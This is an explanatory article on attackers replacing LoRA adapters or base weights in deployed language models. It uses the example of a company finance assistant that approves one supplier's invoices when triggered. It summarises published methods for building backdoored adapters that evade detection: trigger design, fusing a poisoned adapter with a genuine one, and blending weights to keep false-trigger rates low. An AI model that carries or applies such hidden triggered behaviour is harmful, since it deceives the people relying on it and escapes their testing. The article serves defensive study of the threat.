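# Malicious replacement of LoRA adapters and base weights in deployed language models

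## The parts of a deployed language model and what it means to substitute one

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The code that does this is fairly short and differs little between models. Almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Changing the weights can change the model's behaviour, and a person cannot tell what a change will do by looking at the numbers.

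In a malicious replacement, an attacker swaps out some or all of a model's weights after an organisation has tested, approved and deployed it. The system goes on answering under the same name. Many deployments now split their weights between one large base set that all users share and small add-ons, such as LoRA adapters, that specialise it, and an attacker can replace either.

### Base weights and adapters

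Developers produce a model in stages, starting with pre-training, which sets the weights from scratch using an enormous body of general text. Few organisations can afford this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or draft contracts in a house style. Standard fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each specialised version is as large as the original model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. One copy takes about 350 GB, so a hundred specialised copies take about 35 TB.

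Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights untouched and trains a small set of extra parameters (two thin matrices whose product the model adds to a selected weight matrix). The original model is called the base model, its parameters are the base weights, and the extra parameters are the adapter. For GPT-3, each task's adapter took up 35 MB, and a hundred specialised versions came to about 354 GB, nearly all of it the single shared copy of the base weights. The method spread quickly. People had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), which describes a system for serving thousands of them at once.

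GPT-3's ratio of one to ten thousand is an extreme case. *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, part of the documentation for KServe, an open-source platform for running models, gives typical sizes of 50 to 500 MB for an adapter and 10 to 100 GB for a full model, a ratio of about one to two hundred. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) puts the adapter at about one per cent of the base, or 2 GB for a base of 200 GB. The ratio depends largely on how many matrices the adapter modifies and how thin its own matrices are. At any of these ratios, someone can copy the adapter file in moments, but copying the base takes longer.

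Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are freely available, to use as the base, and trains four adapters on its own documents, one each for finance, legal, human resources and engineering. Employees see four assistants with different behavior and knowledge, but all four run on the same large model.

### What the server loads

The weights cannot answer a question alone. To run the assistant, the company's server has to load at least six things.

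| Component | What it does | In the company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Hold the parameters of the pretrained or instruction-tuned model | One set, common to all departments |
| Adapter | Holds the extra parameters that specialise the base | One per department |
| Configuration | Gives the software the number and size of the layers and, for an adapter, the matrices it attaches to and how strongly | One file for the base and one for each adapter |
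| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered fragments (tokens) and back again | Usually comes with the base |
| Chat template | Joins instructions, earlier messages and the new message into one string, with markers between them | Usually comes with the base |
| Inference code | Loads everything else, does the arithmetic and picks each next token | A serving program that the company installs |

Only the base weights and the adapter contain what the model has learned, but the other parts can also change its output. Instruction-tuned models from Mistral and from Google's Gemma family expect different markers around a user's message. *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten base models and followed each model's own convention to query it properly. Configuration can matter even more. *LoRA Adapters*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, warns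 about a setting that describes how the parameters of certain adapters are laid out. The server uses the operator's description without inspecting the file. If the description is wrong, the parameters are loaded into the wrong places without an error, and the model produces garbage even though every weight is genuine.

### Merged and separate adapters

An operator can deploy an adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it into the base model by multiplying the adapter's thin matrices together, adding the result to the base weights and storing the sum. This produces an ordinary model the same size as the base, with no separate adapter. Hu and colleagues recommended merging for production because the merged model runs as fast as the base. The second is to keep the adapter in its own file and have the server add its contribution during each computation. Both methods give the same answers, apart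 from rounding, because the arithmetic is linear.

Merged models take more storage than separate adapters and are less flexible to serve. If the company's base takes 100 GB and each adapter 500 MB, four merged models need 400 GB, while one base with four separate adapters needs 102 GB. Merging also ties the weights in memory to one task. Servers depend on batching for efficiency, but as Hu and colleagues noted, a server with merged weights cannot easily handle requests for different adapters in the same batch.

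A server can undo a merge by subtracting the adapter's contribution from the weights, and can then merge another adapter. *Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024) describes a server that merges and unmerges adapters while it runs, in under 10 milliseconds, and that can keep one adapter merged while it applies others separately. The weights in memory on such a server may differ from the approved base file for legitimate reasons, which makes it harder to tell an attack from normal operation. Operators also use the word "merging" for combining several adapters into one. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes methods that do this by taking a weighted sum.

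### One base, many adapters

With separate adapters, a single server can run all four assistants at once. When an employee in finance asks about an invoice, the request includes a model name, such as "finance-assistant". In vLLM, a request names an adapter in the same field it would use for a full model, so the adapter looks like a full model to the calling program. The server matches the name to a stored adapter and loads the file if it is not already in memory. It then applies the chat template and tokenizer to the message. At each matrix that the adapter modifies, the server computes the base's output and the adapter's contribution and adds them. The server can process a question from the legal department in the same batch. The two requests share the base computation, and each receives only its own adapter's contribution.

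Sharing one base model among many adapters adds very little delay. Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, which sells such services, ran 25 adapters over one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on a single graphics processor. They limited each request to one input token and one output token to isolate the delay from switching adapters. The average request took 192 milliseconds with one user and no adapters, and 199 milliseconds with a hundred users spread over all 25. Those are a vendor's measurements of its own product, but other operators clearly find the arrangement worthwhile. Jaiswal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, analysed a week of traffic in October 2025 from a firm they call Company X, which had more than a thousand adapters in production. The five busiest drew over 70 per cent of requests. They suggest merging those five into the base on dedicated servers and letting the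 rest share machines, so one organisation may well have reason to deploy some adapters merged and others separate.

Operators also change adapters often, and the software makes this easy. KServe lists being able to update an adapter without redeploying the base model as one reason to use adapters. Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving system, can load adapters from local files, cloud storage or a public model hub, and unload them, without a restart, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. In vLLM, an operator can replace an adapter's weights and keep its name, a feature meant for training runs that update an adapter continuously. The adapter name in a request therefore doesn't identify which weights are currently loaded under that name. vLLM's documentation warns that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and that operators should use the feature in production only in an isolated and fully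 trusted environment.

### Integrity, and three kinds of substitution

When the company's engineers install an improved finance adapter, they perform the same mechanical steps as an attacker would, but with authorisation. In information security, integrity means that nobody has changed a system without authorisation. Two related properties are confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, and availability, which means that the system works when people need it. The company loses confidentiality if a rival copies the finance adapter, and availability if the server goes down. It loses integrity if someone swaps the adapter without authorisation, even if nothing leaks and every employee still gets prompt answers.

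In *AI Integrity*, a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has been neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost money, so companies already have a reason to maintain availability, and for confidentiality there is at least a detailed RAND Corporation report on protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for integrity that maps the threats, sets security levels and gives concrete guidance. Their claim may be slightly too strong, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the property they violate, covers supply chain attacks on generative AI and pairs each category with mitigations. These features don't necessarily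 mean that a company could work out from the taxonomy how to protect four adapters and a base model.

An attacker can break the integrity of the company's weights in three ways. Adapter substitution means replacing an approved adapter, or attaching one where the company approved none. Replacing the finance adapter doesn't affect the legal department, because its requests don't use that adapter. Base substitution means replacing or altering the base weights while leaving the adapters and the rest of the system in place, which affects all four departments. Full-model replacement means serving a different complete model in place of the approved one. The boundaries between these categories depend on how the company deploys the model. Once it has merged an adapter into the base, there is no separate adapter to replace, and replacing the stored weights replaces the complete model.

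### Backdoors and poisoned training

A substituted component that is worse than the original, or biased in every answer, is comparatively easy to notice because the change shows up in ordinary use. A backdoor is harder to find because it is behaviour chosen by an attacker that appears only under certain conditions. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, a meaningless string or something in the context, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. For example, the finance assistant might handle every invoice correctly except those that mention one particular supplier.

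Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. If 190 of 200 invoices from that supplier produce the false approval, the rate is 95 per cent. The rate does not cover invoices without the trigger. A model that approved every invoice would score 100 per cent but be useless to an attacker who hoped to stay hidden, so the rate means little without a measurement of how the model behaves when the trigger is absent.

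Banerjee, in a blog post that preceded the report, doubts that simple backdoors are very dangerous. He argues that testing before release would quite plausibly expose a trigger that fires in many contexts, while a trigger obscure enough to escape testing reaches few victims. This argument is reasonable when a developer tests the model that it then serves, but it is much weaker for substitution, because the attacker's component replaces the approved one after the tests have run.

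Most work on backdoors assumes that the attacker uses data poisoning, which corrupts an approved training process. The attacker plants examples in the training data, and the company unknowingly trains on them and approves the bad adapter. Comparing the running file with the approved file reveals nothing wrong, because they are identical. In a substitution attack, the attacker leaves the approved process alone and replaces the file it produced. Inspecting the company's training data won't reveal the replacement, but comparing the files (by cryptographic hash, for instance) can. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by using poisoned data to train a backdoored adapter on their own computers, then swapping it in for the approved one.

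### How Banerjee and Aarne rank the danger

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning as the top priority, largely because attackers can get access to the data. This covers both pre-training data and the data developers use afterwards. Much pre-training data comes from the public internet, so an outsider can attempt to poison it without breaking into anything. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning later training data generally takes an insider, but an insider can study the company's filters. They give other routes lower priority because they consider them easier to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than its saved checkpoints.

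They then make an exception, writing that they are "concerned about model swap attacks", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with it. The exception is sensible because the reason for the low ranking does not apply to a competently trained replacement, which has no telltale zeros and need not perform any worse. They propose signing checkpoints and verifying checksums of the weights at each stage. Banerjee adds that a swap by someone with access to the deployment infrastructure bypasses every defence that works on data. He also says he would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the checks that would reveal weight tampering of any kind.

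The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. It also concerns developers of the most advanced models, and its account of swaps treats a model's weights as a single object. The company with four adapters, by contrast, did not pre-train its base model, so it inherits any poison the base contains and can do little about it. Its own training data is private and comparatively small. It routinely replaces adapters, perhaps every few weeks, through a mechanism whose documentation advises caution. For such a company, substitution plausibly belongs higher on the list than Banerjee and Aarne place it.

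## How a low-rank adapter changes a model's behaviour

A small adapter cannot teach a model much that it doesn't already know, which limits the harm a malicious replacement can do. However, it can change how the model uses what it knows, and it can do so for some inputs while barely affecting the model's behaviour on others.

### The formula

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Without an adapter, a matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA adds a second term:

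y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If x has d_in numbers and y has d_out numbers, the matrices have these shapes:

- W, the base weights, has d_out rows and d_in columns and stays fixed.
- A has r rows and d_in columns.
- B has d_out rows and r columns.

The rank, r, is typically between 1 and a few hundred, while d_in and d_out are in the thousands. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, and multiplying those by B produces a vector as long as y. The developer chooses the constant α, and α/r sets how strongly the adapter affects y.

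*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, analyses the product BA as a sum of r pieces, each made from one row of A and one column of B. For each piece, the server measures how far the input points along the row, then adds the column to the output in that proportion. The row therefore determines which inputs the piece responds to, and the column determines what it adds. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen of these pairs for each matrix it modifies.

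Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so the adapter has no effect. Training then adjusts both. The scale α/r usually comes from the adapter's configuration file. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026), a comparison of three models on Nepali written in Latin letters, describes a variant of LoRA that divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With α at 64 and r at 32, the usual formula gives a scale of 2 and the variant gives 11.3. A server that used the wrong formula would apply the same two matrices at 5.7 times the intended strength, or at less than a fifth of it. Anyone approving an adapter therefore has to approve its configuration as well as its weights.

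### Which matrices developers adapt

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has seven large matrices. Four belong to attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and three belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters, and many developers followed them.

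More recent evidence favours the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters of about equal size on Llama 3.1 8B, and the feed-forward adapters learned clearly better than the attention adapters. Adapting attention as well as the feed-forward matrices brought no further benefit. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), feed-forward adapters stored about 50% more per parameter than attention adapters on a small test model, and more than four times as much on a larger one. Many developers now adapt all seven matrices, as the Nepali comparison did.

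### Counting the parameters

An adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters for each matrix it modifies, so its total size for Llama 3.1 8B depends on the dimensions of the model's layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 128 dimensions per head for the model, so the key and value matrices each produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers.

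| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Base weights | Adapter at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
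| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | | | 6,979,321,856 | 41,943,040 |

The adapter has about 41.9 million parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the file is about 84 MB. The base model also has two tables that convert between vectors and its 128,256 possible tokens, which bring its total to 8.03 billion parameters and 16.1 GB. The weight files in PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files*, a mirror of the download, add up to 15.0 GB, which matches the 16.1 GB figure if the listing uses binary gigabytes.

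The ratio is about 1 to 190, close to the typical figure that KServe gives. The whole adapter has exactly as many parameters as the four attention matrices of a single layer. Its size grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-1 adapter on the same matrices would have 2.6 million parameters and take about 5 MB. (Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million. Its totals run slightly higher throughout, by the amount that an adapter on the model's output table would add.)

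### A conditional change in two dimensions

An example with two-number vectors shows how an adapter can change the output for some inputs and not others. Let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let A be the row (0, 1), B the column (3, 0), and the scale 1.

Multiplying the input (1, 0) by A gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The adapter adds zero times B, so the output is (1, 0), the same as without the adapter.

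Now take (0, 1). Multiplying by A gives 1, the adapter adds (3, 0), and the output is (3, 1).

In the finance assistant, suppose the first number measures how strongly the model leans towards approving an invoice, and the second records whether the invoice mentions a particular supplier. The adapter adds three units of approval when that supplier appears, whatever the merits of the invoice, and otherwise changes nothing. A tester who tried a thousand invoices without that supplier would find no difference. Trained backdoors exploit this dependence on the input.

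The adapter adds its column in proportion to how far the input points along its row, so an input of (1, 0.1) gives (1.3, 0.1). Because the adapter is rank-1, it can add only multiples of (3, 0). It would need a second row and column to push some invoices towards approval and others towards a different outcome altogether.

### What the example leaves out

In a real model, the example's clean separation mostly disappears. With 4,096 input values and a rank of 16, A gives exactly zero for every vector in a space of at least 4,080 dimensions, but the vectors inside a working model hardly ever lie exactly in that space. Nearly every vector therefore receives at least a small push, which training has to make negligible where the developer, or an attacker, wants no effect. The model also represents a supplier's name as a pattern over many numbers rather than as a single number, and the pattern shifts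 with the surrounding text.

Nonlinear functions between the matrices can make a gradual change act almost like a switch. Llama's feed-forward part passes the output of the gate matrix through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. SiLU turns −5 into −0.03 and 5 into 4.97, so an adapter that moves a gate value from −5 to 5 opens a channel that was almost closed.

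The effects also accumulate across layers. The adapter in the example above modifies 224 matrices, and a change in the first layer alters the input to every later layer. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that the resulting change in a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, may have a much higher rank than r. The adapter can add only combinations of B's r columns at any one matrix, so the rank of the change it adds there cannot exceed r, but the combined change after several layers can.

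Real adapters show something like the two-dimensional example. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At rank 1, multiplying by A gives a single number at each matrix, so they could record 448 numbers for every token and see which text made each one large. One was large for the word "Wait", another for single-letter variables in mathematics, and another for the numerals in chemical names that mark positions on a molecule. A language model used as a classifier judged only about a fifth of the 448 to have such a clean interpretation. The researchers' attempts to steer the model with individual directions were inconclusive, so there is less evidence about how each direction affects the model's behaviour than about which text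 activates it.

### How much a very small update can do

Ward and colleagues built their adapter to measure how much of a large training effect a tiny update could reproduce. They trained it on a thousand worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and compared it with full fine-tuning of the same base model. The adapter had less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the base model.

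| Benchmark | Base | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83% | 91% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49% | 58% | 59% |

The adapter recovered between 73 and 90 per cent of the improvement. AIME has only 30 questions, so the ten-point gap there represents three answers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed, can work with even smaller adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Its explanation is that each attempt ends in a single reward, which carries roughly one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has nearly ten times that many parameters. In *Learning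 to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) devised a form of adapter smaller than rank 1. By training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, they brought a Qwen2.5 model of about eight billion parameters to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they trained on written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, the model needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

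An update of 26 bytes is too small to teach a model arithmetic. The model could already do the sums, and the update made it use that ability more reliably. Thinking Machines Lab ran some of its experiments on Llama because Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen models on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning itself teaches. The same caution applies to Ward's and Morris's results, but it is also relevant here because very few parameters can bring out an ability that a base model already has.

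The same seems to be true of unwanted behaviour, although there is less evidence for it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky bets, write insecure code, or manoeuvre a person into saying a chosen word. For each behaviour, they compared adapters on every layer with a single rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward matrix in one layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, such a rank-1 adapter would have 18,432 parameters and take up 37 KB.

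The researchers measured how often each model, when asked, correctly described the behaviour it had learned. For risky bets, the minimal adapter and the large one both scored 100 per cent. For insecure code, the minimal adapter scored 85 per cent and the large one 82. In the word game, the minimal adapter scored 66 per cent against the large one's 72 for one target word, and 56 against 68 for the other. The researchers suggest that the game demands more complex behaviour, which would fit the idea that rank limits what an adapter can do.

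This evidence is limited in two ways. The scores measure what the models said about themselves, not how insecure their code was, and the researchers reported the best single layer for each task, which makes the minimal adapter look somewhat better than it is. They also found that they could replace the adapter with one fixed vector, added at the same layer for every input, and keep nearly all of the effect. The adapter therefore worked mostly by pushing the model in the same direction on every input. It had changed the model's general disposition, which is a simpler change than learning when to misbehave and when to behave well.

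Even a constant push to a model's activations can have wide effects. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports producing this without an adapter, by adding vectors directly to a model's activations. The misalignment weakened as the researchers restricted the vectors to fewer dimensions, and the paper concludes that the harmful direction lies mostly in a small subspace. If so, a low-rank adapter should be able to produce emergent misalignment too, but this is an inference from a different technique. The effect also depended on the layer, and vectors added at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B caused almost no emergent misalignment.

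Rank may not be the main constraint on what an adapter learns. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), researchers trained adapters on spatial reasoning problems and cut the rank from 16 to 1, leaving 0.09 per cent of the model's parameters trainable. The rank-1 adapter still solved all 128 problems in one test and at least 196 of 200 in another. When they kept the rank at 16 but removed the worked solutions from the training examples, the scores fell to about 30 of 128 and 24 of 200. For this task at least, the quality of the adapter's training mattered far more than its rank.

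### What the theory guarantees

These experiments concern particular tasks. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) asked more generally how high the rank must be for adapters to turn one network into any other.

The analysis begins with a network of L linear layers, all of the same width, whose combined effect is the product of their matrices. An update of rank R in each layer can change that product by a matrix of rank up to R × L, so low-rank updates add up with depth. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the frozen product. The singular values of E measure the size of that difference along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. Under mild conditions, the best adapters remove the RL largest directions of difference, and the smallest error they can achieve is the singular value in position RL + 1. If the target differs from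 the frozen network in only a few directions, low-rank adapters can therefore reproduce it exactly.

Zeng and Lee extend this to simple networks with nonlinear steps. Adapters can make a frozen network match any shallower target of the same width if their rank is at least the width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth. For a four-layer frozen network of width 16 and a two-layer target, a rank of 8 is enough, and in their experiments the error fell close to zero at that rank. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, adapters with a rank of half the width can turn one model into any other of the same size.

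The last result assumes an adapter whose rank is half the model's width. Llama's width is 4,096, so the rank would be 2,048, which is 128 times the rank in our example. An adapter of that rank on the same seven matrices would have 5.4 billion parameters, two-thirds as many as the base, so the result does not prove that an adapter as small as the one in our example can produce every possible behaviour.

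The theorem shows that suitable adapters exist, but not that training would find them. It also rests on assumptions that real deployments don't meet. The proof changes the network's bias terms (constants that a layer adds after multiplying), but Llama 3.1 8B has none in its attention or feed-forward matrices. The proof also leaves out skip connections, the paths that carry a vector around each part of a layer, which practical transformers rely on. The assumption that the matrices are invertible is much less of a problem, because random matrices are invertible with probability 1.

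Distance probably matters for malicious adapters as it does in the theory, so the useful question is how far an adapter's target model is from the approved model. An assistant that behaves normally except towards one supplier behaves much like the approved assistant. It doesn't strictly follow that the two are close in the theorem's sense, which concerns the rank of a difference between matrices, but the experiments with rank-1 adapters make it plausible.

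### Redirecting abilities and adding new ones

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can memorise by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so an adapter could only get better at predicting one by memorising it. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with nearly 4 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. A rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters, added to a pretrained model with half a billion, memorised 93 per cent of 1,600 meaningless 64-token sequences.

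If the same rates held for our rank-16 adapter, it could store roughly 84 to 143 million bits, or 10 to 18 MB. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, but it is a useful guide to scale. One supplier's name and a rule about what to do with it would take up a tiny fraction of that space. A large body of new knowledge might not fit. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary text carries around one bit per token, so the adapter would have room for something like 100 million tokens, while leading models train on tens of trillions.

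Other work also shows the difference between redirecting an ability and adding one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 100 problems to train rank-32 attention adapters to imitate models that had improved through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched the improved models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for all four pairs of models. The paper argues that reinforcement learning had mostly taught the models to choose better among things they could already do. By contrast, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) studied facts that were new to the model and found that adapters have a finite capacity, though raising the rank lets them hold more.

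Thinking Machines Lab found that an adapter trained on more data than it can hold keeps learning, but less efficiently. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared adapters with full training for updating Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with newer information. On questions about events before and after the model's original cutoff date, the lowest-rank adapters did slightly worse than full training, and the higher-rank ones equalled or slightly beat it. So an attacker who needs to add a moderate amount of knowledge could probably do so with a higher-rank adapter, though the file would be larger.

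Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that standard training produces updates whose effective rank is far below the configured rank, especially when the configured rank is high. They suspect that this contributes to LoRA's weaker results on mixed tasks and on tasks learned one after another. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different singular values and directions, even when the resulting models perform equally well.

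For the company with four assistants, this suggests that a substituted adapter is limited mostly by the base model's existing abilities, so a more capable base gives an attacker more abilities to misuse. If the base can already write persuasive emails, judge invoices and produce working code, a small adapter can turn each of those abilities to a new purpose. It is much less likely to make a model that codes poorly code well.

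### How tools and permissions enlarge the effect

A model finishes its computation by scoring each possible next token, and small differences between scores can greatly affect which token it chooses. Suppose the finance assistant must write "approve" or "reject", and with its genuine adapter it gives "approve" a 10 per cent chance. The odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two scores, so odds of one to nine correspond to a difference of about −2.2. A substituted adapter that raises the score for "approve" by 4.4 reverses the odds and makes approval 90 per cent likely. The model then continues from the word it has written, and may well produce a sensible-looking justification for it.

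If the assistant only drafts an opinion for an accountant, the result is one bad opinion, which the accountant may catch. If a program reads the word and acts on it, the same shift of 4.4 releases the payment. The adapter and the text are identical in both cases, but in the second the company has given the software around the model more authority. The adapter's size and rank do not reflect that authority.

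The risk grows when an assistant works as an agent, because it takes many steps on its own and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. If an adapter raised the chance of a harmful action to only 1 per cent per step, a task of twenty steps would have about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action, assuming the steps are independent. They usually aren't, since one wrong search or altered file can cause errors in every later step.

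This argument is based on how such systems work, because experiments with small adapters mostly score answers and seldom measure consequences. There is direct evidence, however, that adapters can change how a model plans tool use. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained adapters so that small models could plan tool calls without being given the tools' descriptions. The adapted models planned better without the descriptions than the original models did with them, and the plans were best at rank 32. The training also damaged other abilities. On general multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 E4B kept about 80 per cent of its original accuracy, and Qwen3-4B kept only 61 per cent. A substituted adapter with side effects that large would be fairly easy to notice, but an attacker's adapter need not have them.

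The company can limit the damage without knowing anything about the weights. A payment cap, a second approver or a read-only database account will still work whichever adapter the server has loaded, provided the attacker cannot also change those controls.

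## Adapters that perform a useful task and hide a second behaviour

To stay in service, a malicious replacement for the company's finance adapter must do its advertised job about as well as the genuine adapter. It must also produce the attacker's behaviour when the trigger appears.

Accuracy alone doesn't satisfy the first requirement. Suppose the finance assistant reads 200 invoices a day, and the attacker's supplier sends one a month. If the backdoor also fires on 1 per cent of the other invoices, it wrongly approves about 40 of them in a month of twenty working days, and somebody in accounts would probably notice. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate and also the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the proper trigger that still produce the attacker's behaviour.

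The requirements conflict. Training an adapter to respond strongly to one phrase tends to make it respond to similar phrases too, and can also make it worse at its useful task.

Most research on adapters with hidden behaviour assumes that the attacker publishes an adapter on a hub such as Hugging Face, where it has to be good enough for strangers to download. Someone who substitutes an adapter inside a company instead has to imitate one particular adapter whose behaviour the staff already know.

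### Adding a backdoor to a working adapter

Dong, Xue and colleagues describe two ways to build such an adapter in *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 paper from the security conference NDSS. They assume an attacker who controls the adapter's training and owns a consumer graphics card, but cannot see users' messages or change how the server picks tokens. They tested rank-8 adapters on Meta's LLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters and on ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English model with 6 billion.

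The method they call POLISHED suits an attacker who has training data for the advertised task. A stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the malicious content read as natural parts of the text. FUSION is for an attacker without such data. The attacker trains a separate adapter that responds far too strongly to the trigger, then adds its update to that of a popular existing adapter. The popular adapter supplies the useful skill and dilutes the excess. (*LoRATK* takes the idea further, merging one backdoor adapter with many task adapters.)

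The main test measured how often a trigger phrase made a chatbot insert a link to a made-up phishing site. Dong and colleagues used FUSION on four existing adaptations of LLaMA at each of the three sizes, and the link appeared in 80 to 100 per cent of triggered answers. When they instead added an ordinary poisoned adapter to the same models, the rate ranged from 0 to 92 per cent.

The poisoned models lost little ordinary performance on most measures. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most four percentage points, and the attacker's text appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of answers to clean questions. Thirty graduate students who compared answers from clean and poisoned models rated the poisoned models' answers very slightly better. When asked to pick out the poisoned model, they scored 0.41 and 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

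However, under two of the FUSION settings, the largest model mixed languages in 40 and 47 per cent of its answers to clean questions, compared with 20 per cent for the base model. Employees would surely notice an assistant that kept changing language, even if its exam scores were normal. On Chinese medical questions with little poisoned data, POLISHED made ChatGLM2 recommend the attacker's drug less than 20 per cent of the time, while the simpler method it was meant to improve on did so over 90 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues think the rewriting model, GPT-3.5, may have followed their instructions less well in Chinese. They also found that the rewritten text varied much more, which gave the adapter less of a fixed pattern to learn.

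### Starting from the adapter's weights alone

An attacker who wants to replace a particular adapter may have its file but not its training data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 89 per cent of 311 public adapters surveyed had no fully public training set. The attack it describes needs only the adapter's weights, its configuration and a public description of its task.

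The attack has three stages. First, another language model writes sample inputs for the task, and the genuine adapter supplies the answers. The researchers favour inputs that produce large values in new positions among the r numbers obtained by multiplying by A, because these inputs exercise more of what the adapter has learned. Second, they train a heavily poisoned adapter on these examples. Its hidden behaviour appears reliably but far too often. Third, they blend this adapter with the genuine one. They scale each of the r numbers up or down, measure how much the model's ordinary output changes, and keep more of the genuine weights where the change is large.

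Chen and colleagues tried this on six public adapters, at least five of them for Llama models with seven billion parameters. Each task has its own score, and a higher score is better for every adapter except the news writer.

| Adapter's task | Hidden behaviour | Genuine score | Altered score | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether replies are safe | Calls harmful replies safe | 93.1% | 95.4% | 82% | 7% |
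| General chat | Disparages one politician | 0.83 | 0.82 | 78% | 35% |
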